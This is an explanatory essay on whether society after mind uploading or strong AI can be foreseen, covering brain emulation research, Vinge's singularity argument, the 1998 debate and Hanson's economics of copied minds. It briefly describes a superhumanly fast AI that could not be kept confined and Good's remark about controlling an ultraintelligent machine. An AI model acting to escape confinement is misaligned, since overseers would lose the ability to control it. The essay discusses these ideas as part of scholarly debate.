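# Society after mind uploading or strong AI: what can be foreseen and what cannot

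## Uploads, strong AI and the claim of radical change

Mind uploading is a hypothetical technology that would copy a person's mind into a computer, where the copy would go on thinking and acting as that person does. Strong AI is artificial intelligence that can do whatever a human mind can do. Nobody has built an upload, and people dispute whether any present machine comes near strong AI. Since the 1950s, mathematicians, novelists, economists and philosophers have argued about how either would change society. Many expect a change at least as large as the rise of farming or industry, but they disagree about how much of it can be predicted. Some hold that forecasting becomes impossible once minds greater than human exist, while others have described wages and working life in an upload society in detail.

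### What the terms mean

An upload is a working computer model of one person's brain that behaves as that person would. Neuroscientists call the general technique brain emulation, and the economist Robin Hanson calls the resulting being an "em". To make one, researchers would first record living brains to learn how neurons respond to their inputs. After the person's death, they would preserve the brain, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick, photograph each section through a microscope and trace every nerve fibre from one section to the next. This scan, which destroys the brain with present methods, would yield a connectome, a map of which neuron connects to which. Finally, they would write a program that models each neuron and connection, and give it a real or virtual body.

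*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces the original's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so through the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

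This distinction became a public dispute in March 2026, when the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video shows a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head and feeds. The model has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the contact points between neurons, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The neural part came from a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, in which all neurons have identical electrical properties and the strength of a connection depends on how many synapses it contains. Shiu's group had tested 164 of the model's predictions by experiment, and 91% were correct, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) ("Can one run a brain from the map of its connections?") in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. Those predictions covered only feeding and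 antenna grooming. Eon connected the model to an existing virtual body. The wiring map stops at the neurons that drive the muscles, so Eon's engineers had to devise their own way to translate nerve signals into leg movements.

Two and a half weeks later, Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington showed that a lifelike walk proves little. For *The digital sphinx* (2026), they connected the wiring of a roundworm, an animal with 302 neurons and no legs, to a virtual fly body through an artificial network trained to reproduce a real fly's gait. The combined model walked, but only the added network had been trained, so the walk was no evidence that the model worked as a fly's brain does. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* accepted the warning but found gaps in the demonstration. One wanted the group to replace the worm's wiring with random wiring, to check that the worm's contributed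 nothing. Another pointed out that fly walking is rhythmic and that worm circuits can also produce rhythms, so the worm's wiring may have contributed to the walk. Neither objection strengthens Eon's case. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote of the recent virtual flies in general that "we have not uploaded flies", and Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, asked the field to agree on definitions and tests of success.

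Strong AI needs no brain scan. It may work on any principle, so long as it can do what human minds do. (The philosopher John Searle used the same two words for a different thesis, that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. Forecasts about society mostly turn on what machines can do, and that leaves Searle's question open.)

Superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) called a mind "weakly superhuman" if it is human-like but runs faster, and "strongly superhuman" if it is also better in kind. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of living as a dog would produce any human insight. An upload could become weakly superhuman by moving to a faster computer, but would have to be redesigned to become strongly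 superhuman.

### How they differ from earlier inventions

Steam engines and spreadsheets make people more productive, but people still have to run them and decide what they are for. Uploads and strong AI could do both, so software could manage a company, an army or a ministry. Earlier machines displaced particular kinds of labour, but the displaced workers could do other work that machines could not. It is unclear what other work there would be for people displaced by strong AI.

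Copying uploads can increase the supply of skill faster than training people can. A country that wants one more surgeon must wait some thirty years for a child to grow up and train. If it has an upload of a surgeon, it needs only another computer and a copy of the file. The copy starts with everything the original knew, but also with the original's blind spots and loyalties, so thousands of copies could share the same flaw. A faster mind can also do more before anyone else reacts. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human lives through a year in just under nine hours. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its jailers, and so experiences a year in about half a minute of their time. He concluded that no one could keep it locked up for long.

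But each copy is only as cheap as the computers needed to run it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a LessWrong forum memo written with the help of an AI model, roughly estimates that running a human brain in real time would take between 10,000 and 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, mostly to hold the state of the synapses in memory. At 20,000 chips each, the world's projected stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 would run about 2,000 uploads. Nobody knows how much detail a neuron model needs, so the estimate could be far off in either direction. If it is roughly right, the first uploads would be curiosities and would affect the labour market only after computing had become much cheaper.

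### The state of the technology in late 2026

AI is much further along than emulation. The leading systems are large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text and then trained further to carry out tasks. A single model can now write working software, solve problems that professional mathematicians find hard and work on a task for hours with little help. People still set most of the goals and do nearly all the physical work, and the models fail at some things a competent person would get right, so researchers disagree about whether any of them counts as strong AI. None of them is an emulation, though Max Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, told the Allen Institute, for *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026), that language models are in a sense brain simulators because they reproduce some human behaviour with a different architecture. The LessWrong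 memo predicts general AI within twenty years, probably within five to ten, and human uploads only afterwards. That order matters because the most detailed forecast of an upload society, Hanson's, assumes that uploads come first.

Researchers have so far emulated only small animals' brains, and only in part. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps the wiring of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) puts the map at over 166,000 neurons, more than any other brain map so far. A human brain has 86 billion, about half a million times as many. A wiring map also omits the exact strength of each connection, the way connections change with learning, and the chemical signals that can switch one circuit between behaviours. To supply these, researchers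 must record brains at work, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that no one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell precision. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of their findings, therefore names data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. According to the LessWrong memo, the most advanced model of a whole animal is still a worm that moves but cannot learn, and it does not copy any individual worm. Costs are falling fast. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected a complete mouse map to take up to 17 years and billions of dollars, while Schons, in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, now thinks one could be made in about five years for $100 million. The Allen Institute reports estimates of three to eight years for a full fly or zebrafish emulation and a few decades for a human one. These estimates come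 from people who work on emulation and have reason to be hopeful.

### Origins of the claim

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 obituary of his friend John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. Vinge, who quotes the passage, thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, not the creation of greater-than-human minds.

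In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

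Good's argument needs a premise about how much further improvement each improvement produces. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which takes off if each improvement in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, the improvements form a geometric series that adds up to ten, and the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the process grows until it meets a physical limit. Good showed that a feedback loop would exist, but his argument does not determine this average.

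In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described a form of uploading in which a robot surgeon replaces a living brain, layer by layer, with a computer model that behaves the same way. He also estimated the brain's computing power. Vinge reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case computers of the time might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

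Vinge compared the coming transition to a black hole in a short 1983 magazine piece, and set out the full case at a NASA symposium ten years later. He based his expectation of radical change on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. Humans can run the trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials faster still would be as far from humans as humans are from other animals. He expected this transition between 2005 and 2030, and thought that people living before it could not know what would follow. He also accepted that it might not happen. If the brain turned out to be vastly more powerful than supposed, computers would improve for a while and then level off, and the result would be a golden age with no further progress.

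### Three claims under one word

By 1998 writers were using "singularity" to mean several things. That year Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* collected comments on the idea from thirteen people. One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguished three claims. *Verticality* is the claim that technological development at some point becomes extremely fast. *Superintelligence* is the claim that someone creates minds superior to human ones. *Unpredictability* is the claim that there is a point beyond which people can foresee nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

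Suppose that by 2050 a superintelligence exists and produces a century's worth of inventions every year. Suppose too that an economist predicted in 2026 that, in such a world, wages would fall and land prices would rise, and that both have happened. This scenario has superintelligence and verticality but not unpredictability, so whether it counts as a singularity depends on the definition. Bostrom thought it a mistake to include unpredictability in the definition, because people then stop inquiring. There could also be superintelligence without verticality, for example if the first superintelligence filled a whole data centre and had to wait years for factories and clinical trials.

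Yudkowsky found a related confusion among enthusiasts. His essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sorts them by whether they stress accelerating change, an event horizon that blocks prediction, or Good's explosion. The moderate versions of these views support one another, but the strong versions conflict. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts both the event horizon, which allows no such description, and the explosion, in which progress would outpace Moore's law.

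### What it can mean to foresee something

Writers who disagree about whether the future can be foreseen often mean different things by foresight. The most familiar kind is the *dated forecast*, which names an event and a time. Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made the case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, a forecast that can be checked when that period ends.

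A *conditional forecast* describes what would follow if something happened, without giving a date. One example is Hanson's claim that cheap uploads would push wages down towards the cost of running an upload. The claim can be sound even if nobody ever makes an upload, but then nobody could test it.

Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work. By itself, this gives a direction of change but no rate or end point. Someone can also foresee that a change will be large without knowing its content. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* notes that one may reasonably expect superintelligent beings to have ideas beyond present human conception without being able to name any of them.

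A *limit* excludes some futures and leaves the rest open. If nothing travels faster than light, no government can run the Milky Way from one capital as governments now run countries, because an order would take about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. This is true however intelligent the government is, unless the physics is wrong.

We can also foresee a question without foreseeing its answer. Suppose a woman makes an upload of herself, the upload makes a copy of itself, and the woman dies. Both uploads remember buying her house. A lawyer can see today that some court will have to decide who owns it, and can even draft a law for it, with no idea how the court will decide.

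In practice, forecasters combine a date, a condition and a direction in one prediction. For example, "By 2045 AI will have put most people out of work" gives a date and a direction (fewer people working), and it depends on an unstated condition, that AI becomes good and cheap enough. If most people still have jobs in 2045, the date was wrong, but the other two parts may still be right.

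## The view that life after superhuman minds cannot be foreseen

Vinge held that people who live before superhuman minds exist cannot know what life will be like afterwards. He came to this view through writing fiction. In 1966 he published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee that becomes highly intelligent through a link to a computer. He then tried a similar story about a human being, but the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it. The LessWrong entry *Vinge law* quotes Vinge's recollection of how Campbell's letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

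### Vinge's argument

An author cannot show a character finding a better plan than the author could, because the author would have to find that plan first. One partial workaround, noted by the novelist Larry Niven, is to have a character solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. This makes the character faster, but the author could still take every step of its reasoning. Vinge suggested another, which is to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to show them as children or in disguise.

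By 1993 Vinge thought that other science-fiction writers had met the same obstacle. He wrote that they had once placed incomprehensible civilisations millions of years ahead, but that their most careful extrapolations now led to the unknowable "soon". He told Strange Horizons that in hard science fiction, which tries to respect known science, readers can often see where an author has added something to keep the background understandable. He did this himself in novels where the laws of nature limit how intelligent anything can become in most of the galaxy.

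All this is evidence about novels, which need far more detail than forecasts. A novelist has to know what a superhuman finance minister says at dinner, while an economist may only want to know whether the minister will raise taxes.

Vinge's second reason was a comparison with animals. In a 2008 interview, which Orban published as *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon, and that people would be just as unable to understand superhuman minds. In a 1998 post he had allowed for a smaller gap, comparing it to the difference between a human and "a chimpanzee (or a goldfish :-)". The choice of animal matters a good deal, because a chimpanzee can learn which keeper brings the food and when he is in a bad mood.

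Vinge's third reason concerns the nature of superhuman minds. Humans are separate from one another and exchange thoughts slowly, through speech and writing. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts at any speed they liked, which would let them copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. For a British science-fiction convention in 1996, he described such a world with billions of linked minds. Some combine into very large minds to work on a hard problem, then break up into smaller ones, perhaps of human size, for tasks that need mobility.

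Familiar words would be hard to apply to such a world. Suppose ten thousand minds merge on Monday to design a power station, and on Friday the merged mind divides into three. It would be unclear how many people lived there that week, whether anyone had died, or whom the client should pay. Vinge thought that even good and evil, as people now understand them, depend on minds being isolated and unchanging, although he expected some ethical notions to survive.

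He never set the argument out formally, but it amounts to this:

1. Technology will produce minds that are better than human minds in kind, as well as faster.
2. Those minds will then decide most of what happens.
3. To foresee what a mind will decide, one must be able to follow its thinking.
4. People cannot follow the thinking of minds as far above them as they are above goldfish.
5. People also lack the concepts to describe how such minds live, because their own concepts assume separate selves of a fixed size.

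Conclusion: people who live before such minds exist cannot foresee what life will be like afterwards.

The argument does not apply to every society of uploads. Vinge wrote in 1998 that uploads that merely run faster "would not become much greater within themselves", and that even immortality would not take them beyond their original design. People could therefore follow their thinking, given time. Hanson's forecast of an economy of human-like uploads is open to the argument only once the uploads start to redesign themselves or merge.

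Step 3 is the most doubtful. Someone who plays chess against a grandmaster cannot foresee the grandmaster's moves but can foresee losing, a combination Yudkowsky calls Vingean uncertainty. In his 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he separates the core of Vinge's position from its strong form. The core is that greater-than-human minds would make the future different in kind, and stranger than most science fiction. The strong form is that the future after such minds is absolutely unpredictable, on the grounds that nobody can name the chess computer Deep Blue's next move without playing as well as Deep Blue. This does not follow, because most forecasts are about something much coarser than the next move.

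### Why nobody can predict a new concept in detail

A better argument for unpredictability comes from philosophers who were not writing about superhuman minds. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper attacked the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its future course. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. The argument depends most on the second premise, which Popper defended by saying that we cannot know today what we shall only discover tomorrow. He also claimed to have proved that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

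Alasdair MacIntyre took up the argument in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981) and illustrated it with a conversation set in the Stone Age. One man predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When his companion asks what a wheel is, he describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel because he has just invented it. Anyone who can predict a new concept in detail already has that concept. MacIntyre added that an unpredictable event may still be explicable. For example, a historian may later be able to explain why somebody invented the wheel at that place and time.

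This argument does not depend on how clever future minds will be, so it is stronger than the one that compares humans to goldfish. It rules out any forecast that would have to state an idea nobody has had yet. If superhuman minds govern themselves by a theory of justice that no human has thought of, no human can now write down their laws.

But people can often predict what an invention will do without knowing how it will work. Vinge himself remarked that "a bright fellow like Mark Twain could predict television". In 1898 Twain described a device, connected to the telephone network, that let its owner watch events on the other side of the world. He knew nothing about the electronics this would require, but he did need the ideas of seeing at a distance and of a telephone network, so the argument still applies to those ideas. Similarly, nobody could have predicted a spam filter without some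 idea of e-mail, because it serves a need that e-mail created. Forecasts of function work best for needs that people already have.

Popper and MacIntyre both accepted that other kinds of social prediction are possible. Popper said economists could still test a theory by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. MacIntyre listed several things that make social life fairly predictable, including timetables and statistical regularities. A railway company, for example, can predict how many people will travel on Monday without knowing what any of them will be thinking about.

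Their argument also applies to ordinary history, whether in 1900 or now, so by itself it does not show that superhuman minds would make any special difference. It does suggest that forecasts stay useful for less time when new concepts arrive faster. Suppose a forecast made with today's concepts stays useful for thirty years at the present rate of invention. If superhuman minds produced new concepts a hundred times as fast, and if new concepts are mainly what makes forecasts fail, a similar forecast would last less than four months.

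The argument also stops short of Vinge's claim because Popper and MacIntyre wrote about concepts that nobody has *yet*. An engineer from 1800 could not have predicted the transistor, but a good teacher could explain it to him in a few months. Vinge suspected that people could never grasp the important ideas of superhuman minds, even with a teacher, just as a goldfish could never understand an interview.

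### The 1998 debate

The comments that Hanson collected in 1998 are the most thorough test of Vinge's claim. Hanson invited 34 people, of whom 13 took part. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were invited but did not take part. Vinge replied to each commentator, and an open discussion followed from 6 to 20 September on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical technology. Vinge noticed that most of the commentators accepted that a human-level machine could be built, which most people he met doubted. They objected instead to the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

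In his own comment, Hanson disputed Vinge's goldfish comparison, which assumes that no creature can understand others far more intelligent than itself. Hanson thought that understanding depends mainly on whether a creature can think abstractly at all and on how much it knows about minds. Goldfish don't understand people because they lack abstract thought, but humans have it, and their language and logic can express a very wide range of claims, including claims about minds unlike their own. Even if the best future minds worked by undiscovered principles, Hanson saw little reason to think people could not learn them. He cited quantum computers, about which researchers had learned a great deal after only a few years of serious work.

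Damien Sullivan, another commentator, expected superhuman minds to differ from human ones as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes. The larger machine can do things the smaller one cannot, but both are general-purpose computers, whereas a wristwatch is not. Belief in a gap like the one between a computer and a wristwatch seemed to him a matter of faith.

This is a good reply to the claim that superhuman minds are incomprehensible in principle, but a weaker defence of forecasting, because a forecast has to come before the event. The mailing-list post *Re: The Singularity*, which takes Hanson's side, illustrates the problem with an old processor that tries to break codes a far newer one generates and changes every day. It may eventually succeed, but by then the code is out of date. The post counts this as understanding, which it is, but a government that understood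 its superhuman rivals ten years late could not plan for their actions.

In the discussion by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney suggested that humans might predict some simple things about superhuman minds without appreciating their thoughts, much as insects do with people. An insect probably understands nothing, he wrote, but its instincts contain a rough model of the world, which predicts people fairly well in the few respects that matter to the insect. Butterflies avoid large animals, and some of the humans they flee would have caught them. Lice and cockroaches live off people very successfully.

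Finney showed that a large gap in intelligence does not make prediction impossible, but the analogy is less comforting than Finney made it. Natural selection fitted insects' instincts to large animals over millions of years by killing the insects whose instincts were wrong, and humans have no such history with superhuman minds. Insects' instincts also give them no defence against new kinds of human act, such as the use of insecticide. People might still fail to predict the things that matter to their survival.

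Bostrom read Vinge as claiming that nobody *can* have knowledge of the world after superhuman minds, which is a stronger claim than that we do not have it now. He reasoned that people who believed this would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, because they could not tell which present actions would help. This does not prove the claim false, since our situation might really be that bleak, but it conflicts with Vinge's other views. In 1993 Vinge had written that people are free to set the initial conditions, as one might start an avalanche in a less harmful way, though he doubted that anyone would know how. That advice makes sense only if people can know at least a little about what their actions would lead to.

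The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg had complained that talk of an unpredictable future ends all inquiry, much as "It is the Will of God" does for some believers, and that it makes people feel helpless. Hanson quoted this against Vinge and asked him to rebuke admirers who scolded others for trying to forecast. According to Damien Broderick, who quoted the complaint at more length, its target was slightly different. Sandberg distinguished several ideas of the singularity and aimed the remark at "Transcension", in which people become something wholly different and unknowable. He treated the prediction horizon, a date after which events become too strange to follow, as a separate idea, and Vinge replied that this horizon was part of what he had meant. Still, Vinge's word "unknowable" invited the reaction that Sandberg disliked. The post *Incomprehensible Minds* shows how believers could protect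 the claim from any evidence. If researchers who study minds keep arriving at the same few concepts, a believer can always say that the important concepts are beyond those researchers.

The physicist Michael Nielsen asked what it means for something to be predictable. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain who would win, but the evidence made Bill Clinton much more likely to win than Bob Dole. By that standard, a future is unpredictable only if we have no grounds for thinking any one outcome more likely than another. Nobody in the debate showed that this is true of every question about the world after superhuman minds, as the strong claim requires.

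### Vinge's milder claim

Vinge answered that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind at the human level could understand higher ones in general terms. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he defended a milder one, that superhuman minds would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He also admitted that a more level-headed picture of these minds had come to seem more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He suggested that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, but have extraordinarily good intuition because it drew on a vast amount of unconscious processing. Such a creature would be fairly easy to imagine, since people also depend on unconscious mental work.

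On the rebuke Hanson wanted, Vinge said that he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds and that, if they arrived gradually, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death". In effect, he agreed with Bostrom and Sandberg that people should keep thinking about what comes afterwards.

Vinge never gave up the strong claim that life after superhuman minds cannot be foreseen. In Wired's *Singular Visionary*, an interview that Elon University dates to 1995, he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In the 2008 interview, he said he held this view more strongly than most people. But he also treated the singularity as one scenario among several. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he called it a little extreme, but also the most likely scenario that does not end in disaster.

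Hanson, Finney, Bostrom, Sandberg and Nielsen all object to the claim that people can know nothing about life after superhuman minds. Their objections do not rule out the milder claim that progress would then be harder to understand than it has been so far. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a post of 7 September, found the milder wording hard to object to and disputed the timing instead. He wrote that most people would agree that our descendants in a billion years may be very hard to imagine. Vinge expected the same within a few years of the first superhuman AI, and Hanson thought he had given no analysis to support that speed. Max More, who also commented, expected a slower change for his own reasons. On 16 September Hanson complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come with superhumans. The milder claim is safer than the strong one, but forecasters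 cannot use it to decide which questions to give up on.

Two other contributions bear on the mild claim. Sullivan argued that superhuman minds already exist, in the form of companies. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet firms design and build them. A firm's chief executive makes decisions that rest on more thinking than any one person could do. If he is right, people have long lived among superhuman agents and have learned to foresee some of what they do. Sullivan thought that linking minds directly would transform the lives of those linked, while an economist might see only a modest rise in national income. His argument is persuasive about output and organisation, but less so about ideas, because every idea inside a present-day firm is one that some human employee can hold.

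Michael Lorrey objected that people who improve their own minds along the way would see further ahead at each stage, so they would never reach a point where the future became unforeseeable. Vinge agreed that those who became more than human might cope easily with the change, but he doubted that they would still be the same people. He wrote that a child develops from an embryo of four cells, yet it would be odd to call this merely enhancing the embryo. If he is right, only our successors will see further, and their foresight cannot help anyone making a forecast today.

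These exchanges settled little about how large the gap would be. In a reply to Hanson, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky said that much of the debate consisted of "battling analogies" that nobody could resolve. He thought progress was possible only by arguing about how a specific AI would work. Anyone who used the goldfish, insect or wristwatch analogy was already assuming how far superhuman minds would differ from ours, and in 1998 nobody had such a mind to examine.

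### Predicting a life and imagining it

Some of the appeal of the strong claim comes from confusing ignorance of what superhuman minds would experience with ignorance of what they would do. Bostrom separated the two in his comment. Suppose we knew that superhuman minds would fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible. We might still have no idea what their most intense pleasures felt like, and in that sense they could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. But Bostrom wrote that this would not stop ordinary humans from usefully predicting much of their behaviour.

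The philosopher L. A. Paul has since analysed this kind of ignorance in *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is *epistemically* transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned otherwise, and *personally* transformative if it changes what they care about most. Her main example is having a first child, which can do both. A statistician can tell a couple roughly how much sleep they will lose and how their spending will change. On Paul's view, nobody can tell them what being parents will be like for them, and they cannot work it out by imagination.

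People can also easily imagine a life without being able to predict it. The night before a close election, a voter can picture life under either candidate without knowing which will win.

Vinge asks what it would be like for minds to merge and divide, and says that one "begins to feel" how strange that era will be. He is mostly describing a failure of imagination in Paul's sense. This failure is real evidence that we cannot know those lives from the inside, but only weak evidence that we cannot predict how much electricity the minds would use or whether they would trade with one another. The exceptions are forecasts whose terms assume separate selves. For example, "The population will double by 2100" has no clear meaning if ten thousand minds can merge into three within days.

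Paul is mainly concerned with choice. In one of her examples, a person can become a vampire. The person's friends have all done it and say that life is wonderful, but they now judge by a vampire's tastes. Someone who could merge with a superhuman mind would be in the same position. Even if surveys predicted very reliably that she would be glad afterwards, she could not learn from them what she was choosing or whether she would still be the same person.

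## The view that existing social science still applies

Robin Hanson had already published his own forecast, *If Uploads Come First* (1994), when he disputed Vinge's goldfish comparison in 1998. In it, he agreed that most of the distant future is hard to foresee because so many other changes may come first, but he thought uploads were an exception. They would arrive suddenly, and because they would be human minds on new hardware, what economists and psychologists know about people would also apply to them. Hanson later expanded the essay into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), which covers topics from cooling pipes to religion.

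### Hanson's method

In a talk he also called *The Age of Em*, Hanson distinguished three ways of studying the future: extending a trend, imagining a new technology and guessing when it will arrive, and asking how a given technology would change the rest of the world. He takes the third approach to uploads. He thinks people neglect it because many technologists don't believe social science can answer such questions.

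He assumes that brain emulation exists and is cheap, and changes as little else as possible. His most important simplification is to treat each upload as a black box. People can copy it, erase it, or run it faster or slower, but they don't understand it well enough to merge two uploads or to give one person's musical skill to another. He also allows a limited set of small adjustments, which he calls tweaks.

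Next he takes theories that most specialists accept in physics, computer science, economics and other fields, and works out, one field at a time, what they imply for a world with uploads. When a question gets hard, he moves on to the next. He then combines the answers into one consistent scenario. Where he needs a number that nobody knows, he uses the most likely value or a simple one.

Hanson looks for the state a society of emulated minds would settle into, because people in the middle of a great change are anxious and hard to predict. He mainly uses supply and demand, assuming many competing buyers and sellers and little regulation. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) explained that he was not ruling out regulation or concentrations of power, but used competitive markets as a baseline because economists predict most reliably there. His forecast is conditional, describing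 what would happen if people did little to prevent it.

Hanson claims only modest confidence in his analysis. He expects it to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without that condition. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who reviewed the book at length, quotes this estimate in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. Given these figures, Alexander found the book's level of detail odd, since it has two pages on how uploads might swear. If a scenario contains ten independent details and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. It therefore makes more sense to judge Hanson's deductions one at a time. The most important is the deduction about wages.

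### Why cheap copying lowers wages

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care whether there are more of her, so she asks only whether the copy would find its life worth living. It would start without her possessions, spouse or job, and might have to repay a loan for its hardware, but it could earn a lawyer's wage. If that wage covers the loan and a tolerable life, she agrees. The same reasoning applies to each later copy, but each one competes for work and pushes the wage down a little. The copying stops when the wage reaches the lowest level she would accept for a copy.

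Even if most uploads refused to copy themselves, wages would not stay up, because the few who agreed could supply as many lawyers as the market would take. Hanson assumes only that too many uploads would agree for them to collude on wages. A large fraction of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one woman. Many of the previous lawyers would lose their jobs, even though there would be more lawyers overall.

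An invented example shows how the wage depends on the cost of running a copy. Suppose the hardware for one copy costs 100,000 dollars, interest and depreciation come to 20% of that each year, and electricity and upkeep cost another 2,000 dollars. The copy then costs 22,000 dollars a year to run. If human lawyers earn 150,000, an investor can run a copy, undercut them and still make a large profit. Other investors can do the same, and competition between them lowers the wage until it is close to 22,000. If the hardware costs half as much, the wage falls to 12,000, although the copied lawyer is as skilled as before. A copy that insists on a third of its running time for leisure needs a year and a half to do a year's work. That work costs 33,000 dollars, so copies that rest less will undercut it.

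The argument implies that wages would fall, but how far depends on the cost of hardware. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, once a thousand people have been scanned and a thousand useful tweaks exist. But the LessWrong memo estimated that one brain would need about 20,000 chips. At an assumed 25,000 dollars each, the hardware for one upload would cost 500 million dollars, with interest and depreciation of 100 million dollars a year. Hardware costs would have to fall by a factor of almost 700 before the first copy of the lawyer in the example could compete with a human earning 150,000 dollars a year, even if electricity were almost free.

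The bioethicist James Hughes had understood Hanson to say that uploads would put people out of work by being far more capable. In their 2006 debate, Hanson answered that his main argument was about cost, and that an upload no cleverer than the lawyer it was copied from would have the same effect on wages. He added that upload wages could stay far above the cost of making uploads only if population controls much harsher than China's prevented most uploads from existing.

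Human wages would also fall, because an employer could rent an upload instead. Running a copy may cost much less than a human's food and rent, so most humans could not live on their wages. Total income could still rise if the number of workers grew faster than the wage fell. In Hanson's talk, people who own land or stocks get rich quickly, but those who own little besides their ability to work starve unless they have arranged insurance or someone shares with them.

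The first uploads would not replace all workers at once. They would lack good bodies, so Hanson thought janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers'. Copies of one person also think alike, which is a handicap in creative work. If no upload had the right training for a job, an investor could lend one the money to learn it and then copy the trained upload, which would take longer but have the same result.

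Bill Woolsey, a commenter on the economics site Econlib, asked what all these uploads would produce, and why. Hanson replied that a poor economy mostly produces what its members need to stay alive, which for uploads means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communications. The wage argument explains why they would produce it. Each investor profits from one more copy as long as the wage exceeds the running cost, so the population can become enormous even if nobody wants it to.

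### Bodies, speeds and cities

Some of Hanson's deductions come from physics. In 1994 he assumed that running a brain at ordinary speed takes 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of fast memory. He also assumed that engineers could build the nanomechanical computers Eric Drexler described, which have moving parts the size of molecules. An upload about 7 mm tall could then carry its brain in its head, move and think about 260 times faster than a person, and use about 16 watts. A body that small giving off that much heat would glow in air, though such uploads might live under water to keep cool.

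A faster mind suits a shorter body because shorter limbs move faster in proportion. People take about a tenth of a second to react, and their fastest movements take about as long. A mind that runs 260 times faster therefore feels comfortable in a body 260 times shorter, which is about 7 mm for a person 1.8 metres tall.

The LessWrong memo's estimate implies about 6 to 26 times as much memory as Hanson assumed, if each chip holds 80 gigabytes. But the volume of a head grows with the cube of its height, so if memory takes up most of the space, a body two or three times taller would have room for it. Hanson's figures could therefore be quite wrong and the bodies would still be tiny. The calculation applies only if someone can build Drexler's computers.

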